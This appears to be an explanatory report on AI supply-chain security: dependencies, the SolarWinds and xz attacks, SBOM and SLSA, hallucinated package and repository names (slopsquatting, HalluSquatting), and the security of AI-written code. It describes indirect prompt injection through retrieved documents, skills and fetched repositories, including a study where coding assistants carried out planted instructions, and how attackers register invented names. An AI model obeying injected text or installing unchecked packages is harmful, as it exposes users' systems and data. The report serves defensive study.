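# The AI supply chain: models, coding assistants and AI-written code as software dependencies

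## Software dependencies and what AI adds to them

A software dependency is anything a program needs, during development or in use, that someone else makes or runs. Most programs have many. A developer whose program needs to read a spreadsheet or check a password rarely writes that code from scratch, because it is quicker to use a package, which is code that another person or company has published for reuse. Engineers call whoever supplies a part "upstream" and whoever builds on it "downstream". A program's supply chain is all the parts, tools and suppliers behind it.

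AI has added new kinds of dependencies. A program may now send requests to a model on another company's servers, load a model file that somebody uploaded to a public site, or give a model documents and written instructions to act on. An AI may also have written most of the program. Security engineers developed their methods for packages, and whether those methods help with the newer dependencies depends on the assumptions behind them.

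### Packages, registries and build pipelines

A direct dependency is one that the developer picks by name. A transitive dependency is included because another dependency needs it. If an online shop uses a charting package, and the charting package uses another package to parse dates, the shop also depends on the date parser, though its developers may never have heard of it. A typical web application has far more transitive dependencies than direct ones.

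Most packages come from public registries, such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript, where anyone can open an account and publish. A tool called a package manager takes a package's name, finds a suitable version in the registry (usually the newest that meets the developer's constraints), and downloads it. It then reads that package's own list of dependencies and does the same for each one that is missing, until it has them all.

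Many packages include an install script, a small program that the package manager runs during installation, for instance to compile a component for the user's machine. The script runs with the user's permissions, so it can read their files, including saved passwords and access keys, and open network connections. Some package managers now block install scripts unless the user allows them, but this offers limited protection because the package's ordinary code runs with the same permissions as soon as a program loads it. Developers did not choose most of the people whose code gets this access.

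Companies usually build their releases with an automated pipeline, which fetches the source code and dependencies, compiles them, runs the tests and publishes the result, often many times a day. The pipeline needs credentials to do this, such as the key that signs a release or the token that allows uploads to a registry. A malicious package that runs inside the pipeline can therefore reach credentials that no single developer's laptop holds, and an intruder who controls the pipeline can change the software that customers receive.

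### SolarWinds and xz

In his MIT lecture *Open-Source Supply Chain Security*, the programmer Russ Cox (2026) defines a software supply chain attack as "the nefarious alteration of trusted software before delivery". Such attacks can happen in very different ways, as two well-known cases show.

SolarWinds sells Orion, a product that US federal agencies and large companies use to monitor their networks. Intruders got into the company and first tested their access with modified code that shipped in an Orion update in October 2019. By February 2020, they were using a program named Sunspot to replace Orion source files with altered ones during the build, just before compilation, as Krebs on Security (2021) reported from an analysis by the security firm CrowdStrike. The altered files contained a backdoor, Sunburst, and SolarWinds signed the resulting product and sent it out as a normal update.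 The attackers did not modify the source repository, according to SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack*, so a reviewer reading the code there would not have found the backdoor. SolarWinds told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that it had roughly 33,000 Orion customers and that fewer than 18,000 of them may have installed the compromised version, as Krebs on Security (2020) reported. That figure is an upper limit on installations, not a count of the organisations that the attackers went on to exploit.

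xz is a free compression tool for Linux, and many other programs include its library, liblzma. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (Cox, 2024) recounts how someone using the name "Jia Tan" contributed diligently to xz for over two years and eventually gained the right to change the code and publish releases. The attacker then used this legitimate access to plant a backdoor.

The target was OpenSSH, the program administrators use to log in to servers remotely. OpenSSH does not use liblzma, but Debian and several other Linux distributions patch it to work with a system component called libsystemd, which does use liblzma. The attack therefore relied on a transitive dependency that OpenSSH's developers had not chosen. Freund (2024) reports in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* that most of the malicious code was in the public repository, disguised as two compressed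 test files. The line that activated it appeared only in the release archives that distributions download, and it took effect only when someone was building a Debian or RPM package on a common type of Linux machine. Andres Freund, a software developer, found the backdoor because logins had become slow, with a failed login taking 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. By then only a few distributions had adopted the compromised versions, mostly in pre-release editions.

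### The established methods

Developers pin a dependency to make sure that the copy they install today is the same as the one they tested. They fix it to one exact version and, ideally, record its cryptographic hash, a short string computed from a file's contents that changes if even one character does. A lock file stores the versions, and usually the hashes, for the entire dependency tree, including transitive packages, so that every colleague and build server installs identical files. Pinning doesn't protect against a copy that was already bad when the team tested it, and it delays fixes until somebody updates the pinned version.

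Engineers use vulnerability databases to check whether any component has a known flaw. The CVE system (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) gives each publicly reported flaw a number, and databases list the products and versions affected under that number. The xz backdoor, for example, is CVE-2024-3094 and affects versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1. A scanner compares such entries with the versions in a lock file and raises an alarm on a match. Scanners could not detect the xz backdoor this way until Freund reported it, because it had no entry.

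A company that buys finished software has no lock file to inspect and may not know what components the product contains. A software bill of materials, or SBOM, is a machine-readable list of those components. In July 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA and 17 partner organisations updated the baseline for such lists. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) calls for each component's name, version, producer, licence, hash, identifiers and relationship to other components, and includes transitive dependencies. When a new vulnerability comes out, a customer should be able to search a good list for the affected component and, if it is absent, conclude that the vulnerability does not affect the product.

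A digital signature lets a recipient check that the holder of a particular key approved a file and that nobody has changed it since. It does not show whether the release was honest or the build clean. SolarWinds signed the Orion update after intruders had tampered with it, so the update passed the check. In the xz case, the attacker was entitled to publish releases.

A provenance attestation is a signed record of which platform built an artifact, by what process and from what source. The consumer compares the record with what it should contain. For example, if a package is supposed to come from a certain public repository, the consumer can refuse it if the record lists a different source or there is no record.

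How much such a record is worth depends on how hard it is to forge, and that is what the levels of SLSA are for. SLSA (pronounced "salsa") stands for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, and it is an industry specification that the Open Source Security Foundation hosts. On the build side there are three levels above zero, as SLSA's *Build* page sets out:

- At Level 1 a provenance record exists, but anyone could fake it. It mainly catches mistakes.
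- At Level 2 a hosted build platform generates and signs the record, which exposes tampering after the build.
- At Level 3 the platform also isolates builds from one another and keeps the signing key out of reach of the build's own steps. This protects against tampering during the build, the kind that SolarWinds suffered.

SLSA (2025) added a second track, for source code, with version 1.2 in November 2025. The track's levels, defined on SLSA's *Source* page, run from using version control (Level 1) to requiring two trusted persons to agree to every change (Level 4). A track for dependencies is still in development. Pinning, though a basic practice, appears in the specification only among the ideas for a possible fourth build level.

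SLSA compares a bill of materials to the ingredient label on food, and its own rules to the hygiene standards and tamper-proof seals that make the label believable. It acknowledges that a SLSA level does not measure code quality, offers little protection against a malicious producer, and covers an artifact but not its dependencies. SLSA excludes dependencies deliberately, because if a level required every dependency to reach the same level, work would have to start at the bottom of the dependency tree and everyone downstream would have to wait.

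These methods would have had mixed success against the xz attack. A build from the public repository would have lacked the line that triggered the backdoor, and accurate provenance for the release archives would have revealed that they differed from the repository. But "Jia Tan" could have committed that line openly and hoped that nobody would read it, and, as a maintainer, would have counted as one of the two trusted people.

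### What the methods take for granted

All of these methods rely on much the same assumptions about a component. It has a name that people can list and a version they can compare with others. Its content is fixed, because a hash would otherwise be useless. SLSA accordingly defines an artifact as "an immutable blob of data". It has a supplier who can sign a release and answer for it. Finally, people can find its flaws, describe them and enter them in a database, so that a corrected version can follow.

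Ordinary software does not always fit this scheme. Online services change so often that, as CISA acknowledges, a new bill of materials for every change might overwhelm the people who produce and receive it. Programmers also copy fragments of other projects into their own, and the copies no longer carry a name or version. The scheme mostly worked despite these exceptions, but with AI components the same problems become central.

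### An example system

A shop that sells kitchen appliances, for example, might build an assistant to answer customers' questions. When a customer types a question, an embedding model, which the shop has downloaded and runs itself, converts it into a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, so the program can use the list to find the closest passages in an index of the shop's manuals, policies and past support tickets. It sends the passages and the question in one request to a model gateway, software that forwards requests to various model providers and holds the keys to their services. The gateway sends the request on to a hosted model, which writes the answer. For refunds, the assistant also loads an agent skill, a bundle of written instructions with a short script, which one of the shop's developers found online. A coding agent, an AI system that writes code, runs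 commands and installs packages, wrote most of the program.

The table marks which assumptions hold for each of the shop's dependencies.

| Dependency | Name | Version | Fixed content | Supplier | Flaws one can list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary packages | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Model gateway | yes | yes | yes | yes | mostly |
| Hosted model | yes | a label only | no | yes | no |
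| Embedding model | yes | sometimes | yes | sometimes unclear | no |
| Documents in the index | no | no | no | many | no |
| Agent skill | yes | sometimes | not if it fetches more | sometimes unclear | only in its script |
| Code from the coding agent | no | no | yes, once saved | unclear | partly |
| The coding agent itself | yes | for the program, not always the model | no | yes | partly |

The gateway is conventional software, and pins, hashes and signatures all work on it. Its position sets it apart, because a compromised gateway library puts malicious code in the path of every request, as Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing the AI Agent*, a report from a security laboratory at the Chinese company Tencent. They also find that vulnerability databases largely lack entries for AI software of this general kind, and that many projects label their releases in ways that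 scanners cannot compare, using build numbers like "b7824", development snapshots, or a "latest" tag that keeps moving.

The shop never receives a file for the hosted model, only a model name and an address to send requests to. A bill of materials can include the name, but CISA advises marking the hash as unknown when the bill's author has no access to the artifact. A lock file can fix the name in the request, but it can't control what the provider runs under that name.

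The embedding model is a file, so the shop can pin it by hash and check its signature if the publisher provides one. These checks confirm that the shop has the same file as before, but they do not show how the model will behave on untested inputs. Nor can that behaviour be listed as numbered flaws, each with a fixed version. Bills of materials for AI, on which the G7 countries published guidance in May 2026, add details about models and data, but these descriptions do not show how a model will behave on untested inputs either.

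The coding agent's program sits in the shop's own repository and looks like the shop's own work, but some of it may closely follow code from other projects without naming them. CISA advises treating copied and pasted code as a dependency, which assumes that someone knows where it came from. SLSA traces a supply chain back to source code that trusted persons wrote or reviewed, and it defines a "trusted person" as a human. Under this definition, the agent's code counts as source only if the shop's developers review it. SLSA also allows for a "trusted robot", automation that acts in narrowly defined situations and that no single party can influence alone, such as Dependabot, which proposes updates to dependencies. A coding agent that takes on any task and reacts to whatever it reads would have trouble meeting that description.

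The coding agent may not appear on any list, because a bill of materials covers what a product contains and the agent is not part of the product. It runs on the developers' machines with their permissions.

### Prompt injection

The documents in the index are an unusual entry in the table because, by older standards, they are not software. They matter to security because of prompt injection, in which someone places text in material that a model reads and the model follows that text as an instruction.

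An employee could, as a joke, add a sentence to the shop's returns policy telling whoever answers questions from that page to finish with a fact about otters. If a customer then asks how long they have to return a kettle, the search finds the policy, the program puts it into the request, and the assistant replies that the customer has thirty days and adds a fact about otters. Neither the customer nor the shop's developers asked for that fact. The model receives the developers' instructions, the policy and the question together as text, and it has no reliable way to tell which sentences are instructions to follow and which are information to use. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the term indirect prompt injection for this form of the attack, in which the instruction arrives through retrieved content. It describes the attack as blurring the boundary between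 data and instructions.

A hash of the policy would match, and the employee was authorized to edit it. There is no faulty code for a CVE entry to describe. The distinction is even harder to draw with an agent skill, because the shop installed the skill so that the assistant would follow its instructions. Yang and colleagues similarly argue that a model reads the description of a tool it can call as trusted context, so whoever writes the description can steer the model.

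The harm an injected sentence can do depends on what the model can do. Qi and colleagues note that a model in a chat may produce misleading text, while an agent with tools may run code or send data away. The shop's coding agent reads package documentation and error messages all day and can type commands with a developer's permissions, so a paragraph in a package's documentation can work much like an install script.

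## Package names that language models invent

When the shop's developers ask their coding agent for a new feature, the agent usually chooses the packages too. It writes an install command or an import line, and the package manager fetches whatever the registry holds under that name. Sometimes the registry has no such package because the model made up the name, which researchers call package hallucination. If nobody has registered the name, the developer just gets an error and tries again. But anyone can register it, which makes package hallucination a security problem.

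### How a model arrives at a wrong name

A language model writing from memory produces text a piece at a time, choosing pieces that fit what came before, without consulting the package registry. Package names follow conventions that are easy to imitate. The invented name react-codeshift, for example, resembles the names of two real tools for rewriting JavaScript code, jscodeshift and react-codemod. The security researcher Charlie Eriksen concludes in *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* that a model merged the two.

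Other wrong names are real names used in the wrong context. Python programmers install a well-known image library as "opencv-python" but load it in their code as "cv2", so a model trained on many programs that contain "cv2" can easily put that name in an install command. Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, had to handle this mismatch in their detection tool. Models also mix up programming languages. *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024) found that 8.7% of the Python package names that models invented belonged to real JavaScript packages.

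Spelling slips explain only a minority of cases. In the same study, 13.4% of the invented names were within two characters of a real package name, and 48.6% were at least six characters away from every real name. Only 0.17% matched packages that had since disappeared from the registry, although the researchers had expected models to remember such packages.

An invented package name is often the model's most probable answer rather than a chance error, so the same question tends to produce it again. Raising a model's randomness setting produced more invented names, but restricting the model to its most probable words did not lower the rate.

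### From a wrong name to an attack

An attacker can exploit that repetition by asking popular models ordinary coding questions, noting which of the suggested packages do not exist, and publishing malicious code under one of those names. The attack succeeds when a developer later asks a similar question, receives the same name and installs the package. The attacker does not have to contact the developer or tamper with the model. This is called slopsquatting, from "slop", a word for careless AI output. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) credits the term to Seth Larson, a developer at the Python Software Foundation, and its spread to Andrew Nesbitt.

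Attackers were exploiting package names long before slopsquatting. In typosquatting, they register a likely misspelling of a popular package, such as "reqeusts" for "requests", and wait for someone to type it. In dependency confusion, they learn the name of a company's internal package and register it on the public registry, so that the company's package manager may fetch the attacker's package by mistake. Slopsquatting requires neither a typo nor a leaked name, because the language model can invent a name that no package has ever had. A filter that looks for near misspellings of popular packages will therefore miss most invented names.

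### How often models invent names

Spracklen and colleagues presented the baseline study at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. They had 16 models write 576,000 code samples in Python and JavaScript. Half of the prompts were questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow, and half came from descriptions of popular packages. The researchers collected the install commands in the answers. They also asked each model which packages its code needed and which packages the task called for, as a developer with a broken program might. Then they compared the names with lists of packages in the registries from January 2024.

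Of the 2.23 million package names the models produced, 19.7% did not exist. The average rate was 5.2% for the commercial models, all of them from OpenAI, and 21.7% for the open ones. In total, the models invented 205,474 distinct names. To test for repetition, the researchers took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each another ten times. The name recurred in all ten runs for 43% of the prompts and in none for 39%. Most of the invented names (81%) came from only one model, so an attacker who studied one model would have learned little about the others.

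In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) put the same prompts to five newer models in April 2026 and collected 199,840 answers. The fourth version of the study, from November 2026, reports both the share of package mentions that are invented and the share of answers that contain at least one invented name.

| Model | Share of package mentions | Share of generations |
|---|---|---|
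| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% |

GPT-5.4-mini comes last by one measure and first by the other because it gave no usable code for 31.5% of the prompts, and an answer without code cannot contain an invented package.

The best model of 2026 does no better here than GPT-4 Turbo, the best of 2024, which had a rate of 3.59%. The clearer change is that DeepSeek V3.2, the only open-weight model in the group, now has a rate within the range of the commercial models. The comparison is not exact, because Churilov took names from the models' answers and did not then ask the models for lists of packages. The prompts have also been public since January 2025, so newer models may have been trained on them, which would make the 2026 rates misleadingly low.

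Smaller models that people run on their own machines still invent package names much more often. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models, some with under two billion parameters, and found that 24.7% of the Python package names they produced did not exist. The local models that Raj and Sahu tested invented names in 0 to 10% of routine tasks, but in 40 to 73% of prompts written to provoke the error.

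Churilov's work also shows how easily such a count goes wrong. The first three versions compared names with package lists from 2025, so they counted packages published after those lists as invented. They also treated correct import lines as errors when a package's import name differs from its install name, as OpenCV's does. Some of their figures did not follow from the stored data. The fourth version replaces all of these numbers, and its corrections lowered every model's rate by about a fifth. For Claude Haiku 4.5, 189 of the 296 mentions that Churilov removed were import names of real packages. The study of inference-time defences needed a similar correction. Without adjusting for modules that come with Python, its 24.7% would have been 32.3%.

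For the new version, Churilov checked every candidate name against the live PyPI and npm registries, using two separate lookup services for each. A name counted as absent only if both services failed to find it in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. Churilov then compared each existing package's creation date with the time of the model's answer. The name was real if the package already existed when the model answered. Otherwise, the model had invented the name and somebody had registered it afterwards.

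All five models invented 104 of the same names, 88 for PyPI and 16 for npm. A package registered under one of these names could reach users of four AI companies. Outsiders cannot register some of the names, such as the four npm names that begin with a prefix belonging to an existing organisation.

### Whether anyone registers the names

By 7 November 2026, about six months after the models produced them, 25 of 2,282 invented names (1.1%) were in use on a registry. Two of these packages were empty, and one had carried malware, which npm removed. Churilov did not inspect the contents of the other 22. Researchers and defenders also register such names, so a registration alone does not show that there was an attack.

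Churilov accidentally published a list of invented names, which made it possible to test whether publishing such names encourages people to register them. In April 2026 Churilov privately sent the names that all five models had invented to PyPI's security team and the security company Socket. A day later the list also went into Churilov's public code repository, where it stayed until November. Churilov compared these names with unpublished names that exactly four of the five models had invented. In the main test, nobody registered any of 87 published names, and somebody registered two of 101 unpublished ones. The test detected no effect, but it was so small that it could reliably have detected only a large increase, such as from 1% to about 10.5%. The archived copy of the list had also been downloaded only 20 times, so the result is weak evidence of what would happen if a list reached attackers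 who were looking for one.

At least 23 other names that the models suggested had hosted malware in the past. Churilov regards such names as natural targets, since models keep suggesting them after the registries have removed the malware. npm has put harmless placeholders under 13 of them, so nobody else can take those names. It is unclear why the original attackers chose these names, but they may have been hoping for human typing errors.

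If developers ask one of the five models for 1,000 pieces of code, 22 to 34 of the answers will contain an invented name, depending on the model. A rough calculation can assume that each of these answers contains one invented name, that no name occurs twice, and that each name is as likely to be registered as the average name in the study. Six months later, somebody would have registered, on average, 0.24 to 0.37 of these names. Roughly one answer in 2,700 to 4,200 would therefore point to a package that was created after the model suggested it.

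Most of those packages may be harmless. If the single known case of malware were the only one, the rate would be about one answer in 67,000 to 106,000, but an estimate based on one case could be far off. The calculation also leaves out any name that an attacker registered before April 2026, because Churilov's method counts such a package as real. An attacker may still accept low odds per answer, because registration is free and Churilov estimates that a survey of this size costs about $1,160 in model fees.

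### huggingface-cli and react-codeshift

ITPro's *Hackers take advantage of AI hallucinations to sneak malicious software packages* reports that Bar Lanyado, a researcher at the security company Lasso, warned in June 2023 that chatbots recommended packages that did not exist. For a follow-up, Lanyado put 2,500 questions about five programming ecosystems to several models. Willison writes in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* that one name the models repeatedly suggested was huggingface-cli. A command with that name exists, but the package that provides it is called huggingface_hub.

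Around the start of 2024 Lanyado uploaded a harmless package under the wrong name, huggingface-cli. Willison reports 30,000 downloads in three months. The Register reports more than 15,000 authentic downloads, and says Lanyado also uploaded a dummy package with a nonsense name to separate automated registry scans from real installations. At least one large company, Alibaba of China, repeated the wrong name in the installation instructions for its GraphTranslator project, according to Slashdot's *AI Hallucinated a Dependency*, so anyone who followed them would have installed the package without using a chatbot.

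The name react-codeshift spread in a similar way, but its readers were mostly AI agents. Eriksen traced it to a single change to a public repository on 17 October 2025, which added 47 AI-written agent skills, apparently without human review. Two of the skills included an instruction to run react-codeshift with npx, a command that downloads an npm package if necessary and runs it immediately. Other people copied the repository, and one translated the text into Japanese. By the time Eriksen claimed the name on 14 January 2026, 237 repositories contained the instruction.

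Nearly all of these were direct copies and none was a prominent project, so the number is less alarming than it sounds. After the usual burst of automated scans on the first day, the empty package had one to four downloads a day. Eriksen attributes these to agents carrying out the instruction. That is plausible, but the published counts cover only the five days after that first day and do not show who or what downloaded the package.

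People also make this mistake without AI. In *npx Confusion*, Eriksen describes following the documentation of MikroORM, a database tool, and finding that it included a command to run a package nobody had registered. Skills make it easier for written instructions to lead to code being run, because an agent may approve the download itself.

### Invented repositories and skills

Agents also download from places other than package registries. On GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, a repository's address consists of its owner's account name and its own name. People tend to remember only the project's name, so they ask an agent to download it and leave the agent to supply the owner. In *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when the agent gets the owner wrong and an attacker has prepared for that mistake, a combination they call HalluSquatting.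 Even if its code is harmless, a downloaded repository can contain a prompt injection, which the agent reads as it starts work.

The researchers asked six models, without access to search, for the download command for 15 well-known repositories. The models named the wrong owner in 0.9% of answers about five repositories from 2013 to 2018, and in 92.4% of answers about ten popular repositories from 2025. Most of the 2025 repositories were newer than the models' training data, so the models were guessing. In 27% of answers about recent repositories, the error was exploitable because the named owner was an account that did not exist and that anyone could have opened. Later models will know the 2025 repositories, but people will then ask about repositories newer than those models' training data.

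In 1,381 runs, the coding agent Cursor CLI gave the correct address 93.4% of the time when it searched the web first and a wrong one 99.1% of the time when it did not. It skipped the search in about a third of the runs. Whether it searched depended on the model and the phrasing of the request. One Claude model almost never searched when asked to "clone" a project by name, but usually did when asked to print a command.

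Spira and colleagues then placed test instructions in a repository they controlled, under an address that models often invent. Several coding assistants fetched the repository and carried out the instructions in 20 to 65% of trials. Each set-up had 20 trials, all using this one commonly invented address, so the results do not measure the risk of an average download.

The same caution applies to their figure for skills. When they asked an assistant to install 14 skills by display name, it chose an unregistered identifier in 90.7% of 140 attempts. They had picked skills whose names were likely to cause errors. Half had a display name containing a word that assistants tend to drop, such as "skill" in "skill vetter", and the other half had an identifier clearly different from the display name.

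Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Skills That Don't Exist*, tested skill recommendations more broadly, with 15,000 prompts drawn from developer forums and the descriptions of published skills. Across eight agent set-ups, all with web search, an average of 36.9% of the distinct skill names recommended did not exist. This is much higher than Churilov's rates for packages, but Churilov counts a popular real package each time it is mentioned, whereas Yuan and colleagues count each name once. The skill format was also only months old, and many forum questions had no matching skill.

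Search helped Cursor CLI a lot but did little here because the search results contain different information. A search for a popular repository normally turns up its page, with the owner's name in the address. A search for "file-system-operations", one of the invented skills, turns up many pages about file systems, but none of them shows whether a registry has a skill of that name, so an agent has to check the registry itself.

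### Which defences work

The usual supply-chain checks do not identify a slopsquatted package as an impostor, because it does not impersonate an existing package. Its signature and provenance can be valid, since the attacker is its real publisher. A lock file records the package's hash at the first installation, so colleagues who install from that file get the same malware. A bill of materials will list the package, which helps mainly after somebody has discovered that it is malicious.

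Checking that a package exists before installing it doesn't protect against an invented name that an attacker has already registered. The check catches only unregistered names, which the package manager would reject anyway. *PackMonitor* (2026) takes a stronger approach, monitoring the model's output as it writes, with the aim of eliminating invented names entirely. But any such filter needs a list of valid names, and if that list is the public registry, an attacker can add a name to it by uploading a package.

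An age limit makes the package manager refuse anything published in the last few days or weeks. This gives scanners and researchers time to find malware, but it also delays urgent fixes. The limit works best against attackers who have to act fast, but a slopsquatter can wait, because a model keeps suggesting the same name for as long as people use the model. When Churilov checked the registries in November, the youngest of the 25 registrations was already 38 days old, so a 30-day limit would no longer have blocked any that were still available.

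An allowlist is a list of packages that the company has approved. If the shop's build server can install only from that list, an invented name fails whether or not anyone has registered it yet. However, a person has to look at every new package, so Spracklen and colleagues call the method blunt. Approving packages automatically by popularity would save work, but the threshold would have to be high, because Lanyado's empty package got thousands of downloads from bad advice alone.

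Agents can do part of this review themselves by checking a package's age, publisher and download history as well as whether it exists. TrendAI's *Slopsquatting* describes a set-up of the coding tool Cursor that checks each proposed dependency against live registries. Raj and Sahu add a classifier based on ten features of a package's name and registry entry. Across 300 prompts, their pipeline produced code without invented names in 76% of runs, which makes it useful as a warning but too unreliable to be the only barrier.

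Showing the model real names before it answers, a technique known as retrieval, also helps. In the study of inference-time defences, this lowered the Python rate from 24.7% to 11.5%, while several alternative ways of choosing the model's next word raised it. For skills, Yuan and colleagues reduced the rate from 40.8% to 3.2% in four open-weight models, but the best-defended system still named the right skill only about one time in six. Spracklen and colleagues built their retrieval index from the 20,000 most popular Python packages, which made it a kind of allowlist that was harder for a new package to enter. They got a lower rate than with retrieval by retraining a DeepSeek model on valid names. This cut the model's rate from 16.1% to 2.7% but halved the share of test problems it could solve.

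Asking the model to check its own answer is unreliable. Three of the four models that Spracklen and colleagues examined could tell real packages from invented ones with over 75% accuracy. For skills, Yuan and colleagues found an accuracy of 51%, about the same as chance.

There is still little evidence on how well current agents avoid inventing ordinary package names when they can search. Churilov excluded such agents and acknowledges that retrieval might eliminate the problem for them. The newest model in these studies, Claude Opus 4.7, was tested only on skills and without a search tool. Of the distinct skill names it gave, 36.7% did not exist, although its training data was recent enough to include the skill format.

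Registries could protect everyone by blocking the names in advance. PyPI already keeps a list of prohibited names. When its security team reviewed the roughly 120 PyPI names on Churilov's original list, 41 were still available to register. Blocking a few dozen names that several models share would be easy, but most invented names are unique to one model, and each new model will probably invent more.

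## Code written by AI: its flaws and the libraries it chooses

Even if every package the coding agent names is real, the shop still depends on the code the agent writes and the package versions it chooses. Like a package, the code comes from outside the company, but it has no version number or maintainer. No one publishes security advisories for it, which are notices to a package's users about a flaw and the release that fixes it.

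### One flaw in many products

Suppose a model writes this Python function for the shop's search page:

```python
def results_page(query):
    return "<h1>Results for " + query + "</h1>"
```

A customer who searches for "kettle" sees the heading "Results for kettle". The function copies the search term into the page unchanged, and a browser treats text in angle brackets as part of the page's code. Someone could send customers a link to the shop with a script in place of the search term, and their browsers would run the script as if the shop had written it. Programmers call this cross-site scripting, or XSS. A developer can fix it by replacing `query` with `html.escape(query)`, which makes the browser display the brackets as ordinary text.

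If the function came from a package, the maintainer could publish a corrected version, and scanners would alert every shop still using the old one. If a model instead wrote the function separately for a thousand shops, a researcher who finds the flaw in one shop's code can warn only that shop. No database entry identifies the others, whose copies may have different file and variable names.

There is some evidence that models repeat flaws in this way. *AI Code in the Wild* (2025) examined changes to the top 1,000 repositories on GitHub, along with more than 7,000 code changes linked to CVE entries, and found near-identical insecure templates in unrelated projects. The projects did not have the same maintainers, so the templates probably recur because the projects used the same models.

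Static analysis programs are older tools that still help, because they search source code for dangerous patterns and need neither a package name nor a version. Many sort their findings by the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of types of flaw in which XSS is number 79. The shop can run such a program on generated code as easily as on code its own staff wrote.

### How much code AI writes

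Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports one of the highest shares of AI-written code. In its October 2026 filing for a stock-market listing, it said Claude writes 90% of the company's code, according to LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026). In an amended filing, it specified that Claude wrote over 90% of contributions in September and that engineers each contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024, according to 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026). Anthropic produced these figures itself and sells Claude, and few other companies can use Claude as freely.

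Estimates for other companies are lower and vaguer. Veracode, which sells software that finds flaws in code, estimates in its *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) that AI writes roughly half of all committed code in organisations that have adopted AI coding tools. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Stack Overflow survey in which 51% of professional developers said they used AI coding tools daily, though this is a share of developers rather than of code.

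The share of AI-written code in public repositories is hard to measure because researchers first have to identify which code an AI wrote. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) relies on notes that some coding tools leave in a project's history. This method makes false attributions unlikely but misses code that developers pasted from a chat window. *AI Code in the Wild* instead uses an automatic detector, which can find unlabelled AI code but sometimes confuses human-written and AI-written code.

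### Laboratory tests

In a laboratory test, researchers give models programming tasks and check the code for flaws. This makes it easy to compare models, but the rate of flaws depends heavily on the choice of tasks.

In a 2021 test, Pearce and colleagues found that about 40% of the completions by the coding assistant GitHub Copilot had security vulnerabilities, according to *SecureVibeBench* (2025). The tasks were about 20 lines in a single file, and the test did not check whether the code worked, according to a comparison in Zhao, Wang and colleagues' *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025).

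Several later tests count a solution as secure only if it also works, since a program that does nothing would otherwise pass. *BaxBench* (2025) tests models on building the server side of web applications, with 392 tasks that combine 28 scenarios with 14 frameworks. Of the eleven models tested, even the leading ones rarely produced code that was both correct and secure.

Zhao and colleagues built a more realistic test, SusVibes, for "vibe coding", in which people describe what they want and barely review the code they get. It consists of 186 tasks in existing Python projects that average 236,000 lines. Each task is based on a feature that a human programmer wrote with a vulnerability, which was later fixed. The researchers had an AI remove the feature from the older version of the project and write a request for it that did not mention the vulnerability. The agent being tested then had to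 write the feature again, which took 175 lines on average. The researchers ran its solution through the project's functional tests and through security tests based on those that came with the human fix.

SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4, the best of 12 combinations of agent and model, produced a working solution for 57% of the tasks and a secure one for 11.8%. In one task, it wrote the function that checks passwords in Django, a web framework. Its version returned immediately for accounts without a usable password but took measurably longer for unknown usernames. An attacker could time the responses to learn which usernames exist. Ordinary tests would not catch this, because the function accepts correct passwords and rejects wrong ones.

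When Zhao and colleagues told the agent which type of flaw to avoid, the share of secure solutions rose only to 15.1%, and the share of working solutions fell slightly.

These results do not show that agents write less secure code than people. Every SusVibes task comes from a feature that a person first wrote insecurely, so the original human code would score zero on security. Picking features that people first wrote securely would have given humans a perfect score. A fair comparison would need programmers new to the projects to do the same tasks.

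Endor Labs, which sells code-security tools, runs an extended version of the test, described in its *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* (2026). The extended version has 200 tasks from 108 projects, though Endor excludes a few overly strict ones from the scores. Endor tells the agents to follow security best practices but doesn't tell them that the code once had a vulnerability. The table shows selected scores from 2026.

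| Agent and model | Date | Works | Works and is secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4 | February | 55.3% | 7.8% |
| Cursor, GPT-5.5 | April | 84.9% | 24.0% |
| Codex, GPT-6 Astra | September | 82.1% | 34.1% |
| Claude Code, Fable 5.1 | September | 87.2% | 37.4% |
| Claude Code, Fable 5.2 | November | 64.8% | 36.9% |

The rise is large for one year, but memorisation makes the latest scores hard to interpret. The projects are public, so a model may have seen the human fix during training. Endor counts a solution it judges to be recalled as a failure. *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026) reports that this lowered Claude Opus 5's security score from 46.4% to 32.4%. Endor Labs' *Claude Code with Fable 5.2 scores 36.9% SecPass and 64.8% FuncPass* reports that Endor removed 63 solutions for Fable 5.2. The lower functional score in the table therefore does not show that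 Fable 5.2 is worse at programming than its predecessor. It may have memorised more fixes, and nobody knows how it would have done on those tasks otherwise.

Fable 5.1 produced 156 working solutions, of which 67 were secure. *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* (Haynes, 2026) points out that someone has to read all 156 to find the secure ones. At half an hour each and $100 an hour, the review would cost about $7,800, compared with $672 for running the model. This estimate assumes that people do all the checking, and it comes from a company with an interest in selling an alternative to manual review. Most everyday programming also involves fewer security traps than these tasks, which Endor and Zhao chose because each contains one.

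### Veracode's figures

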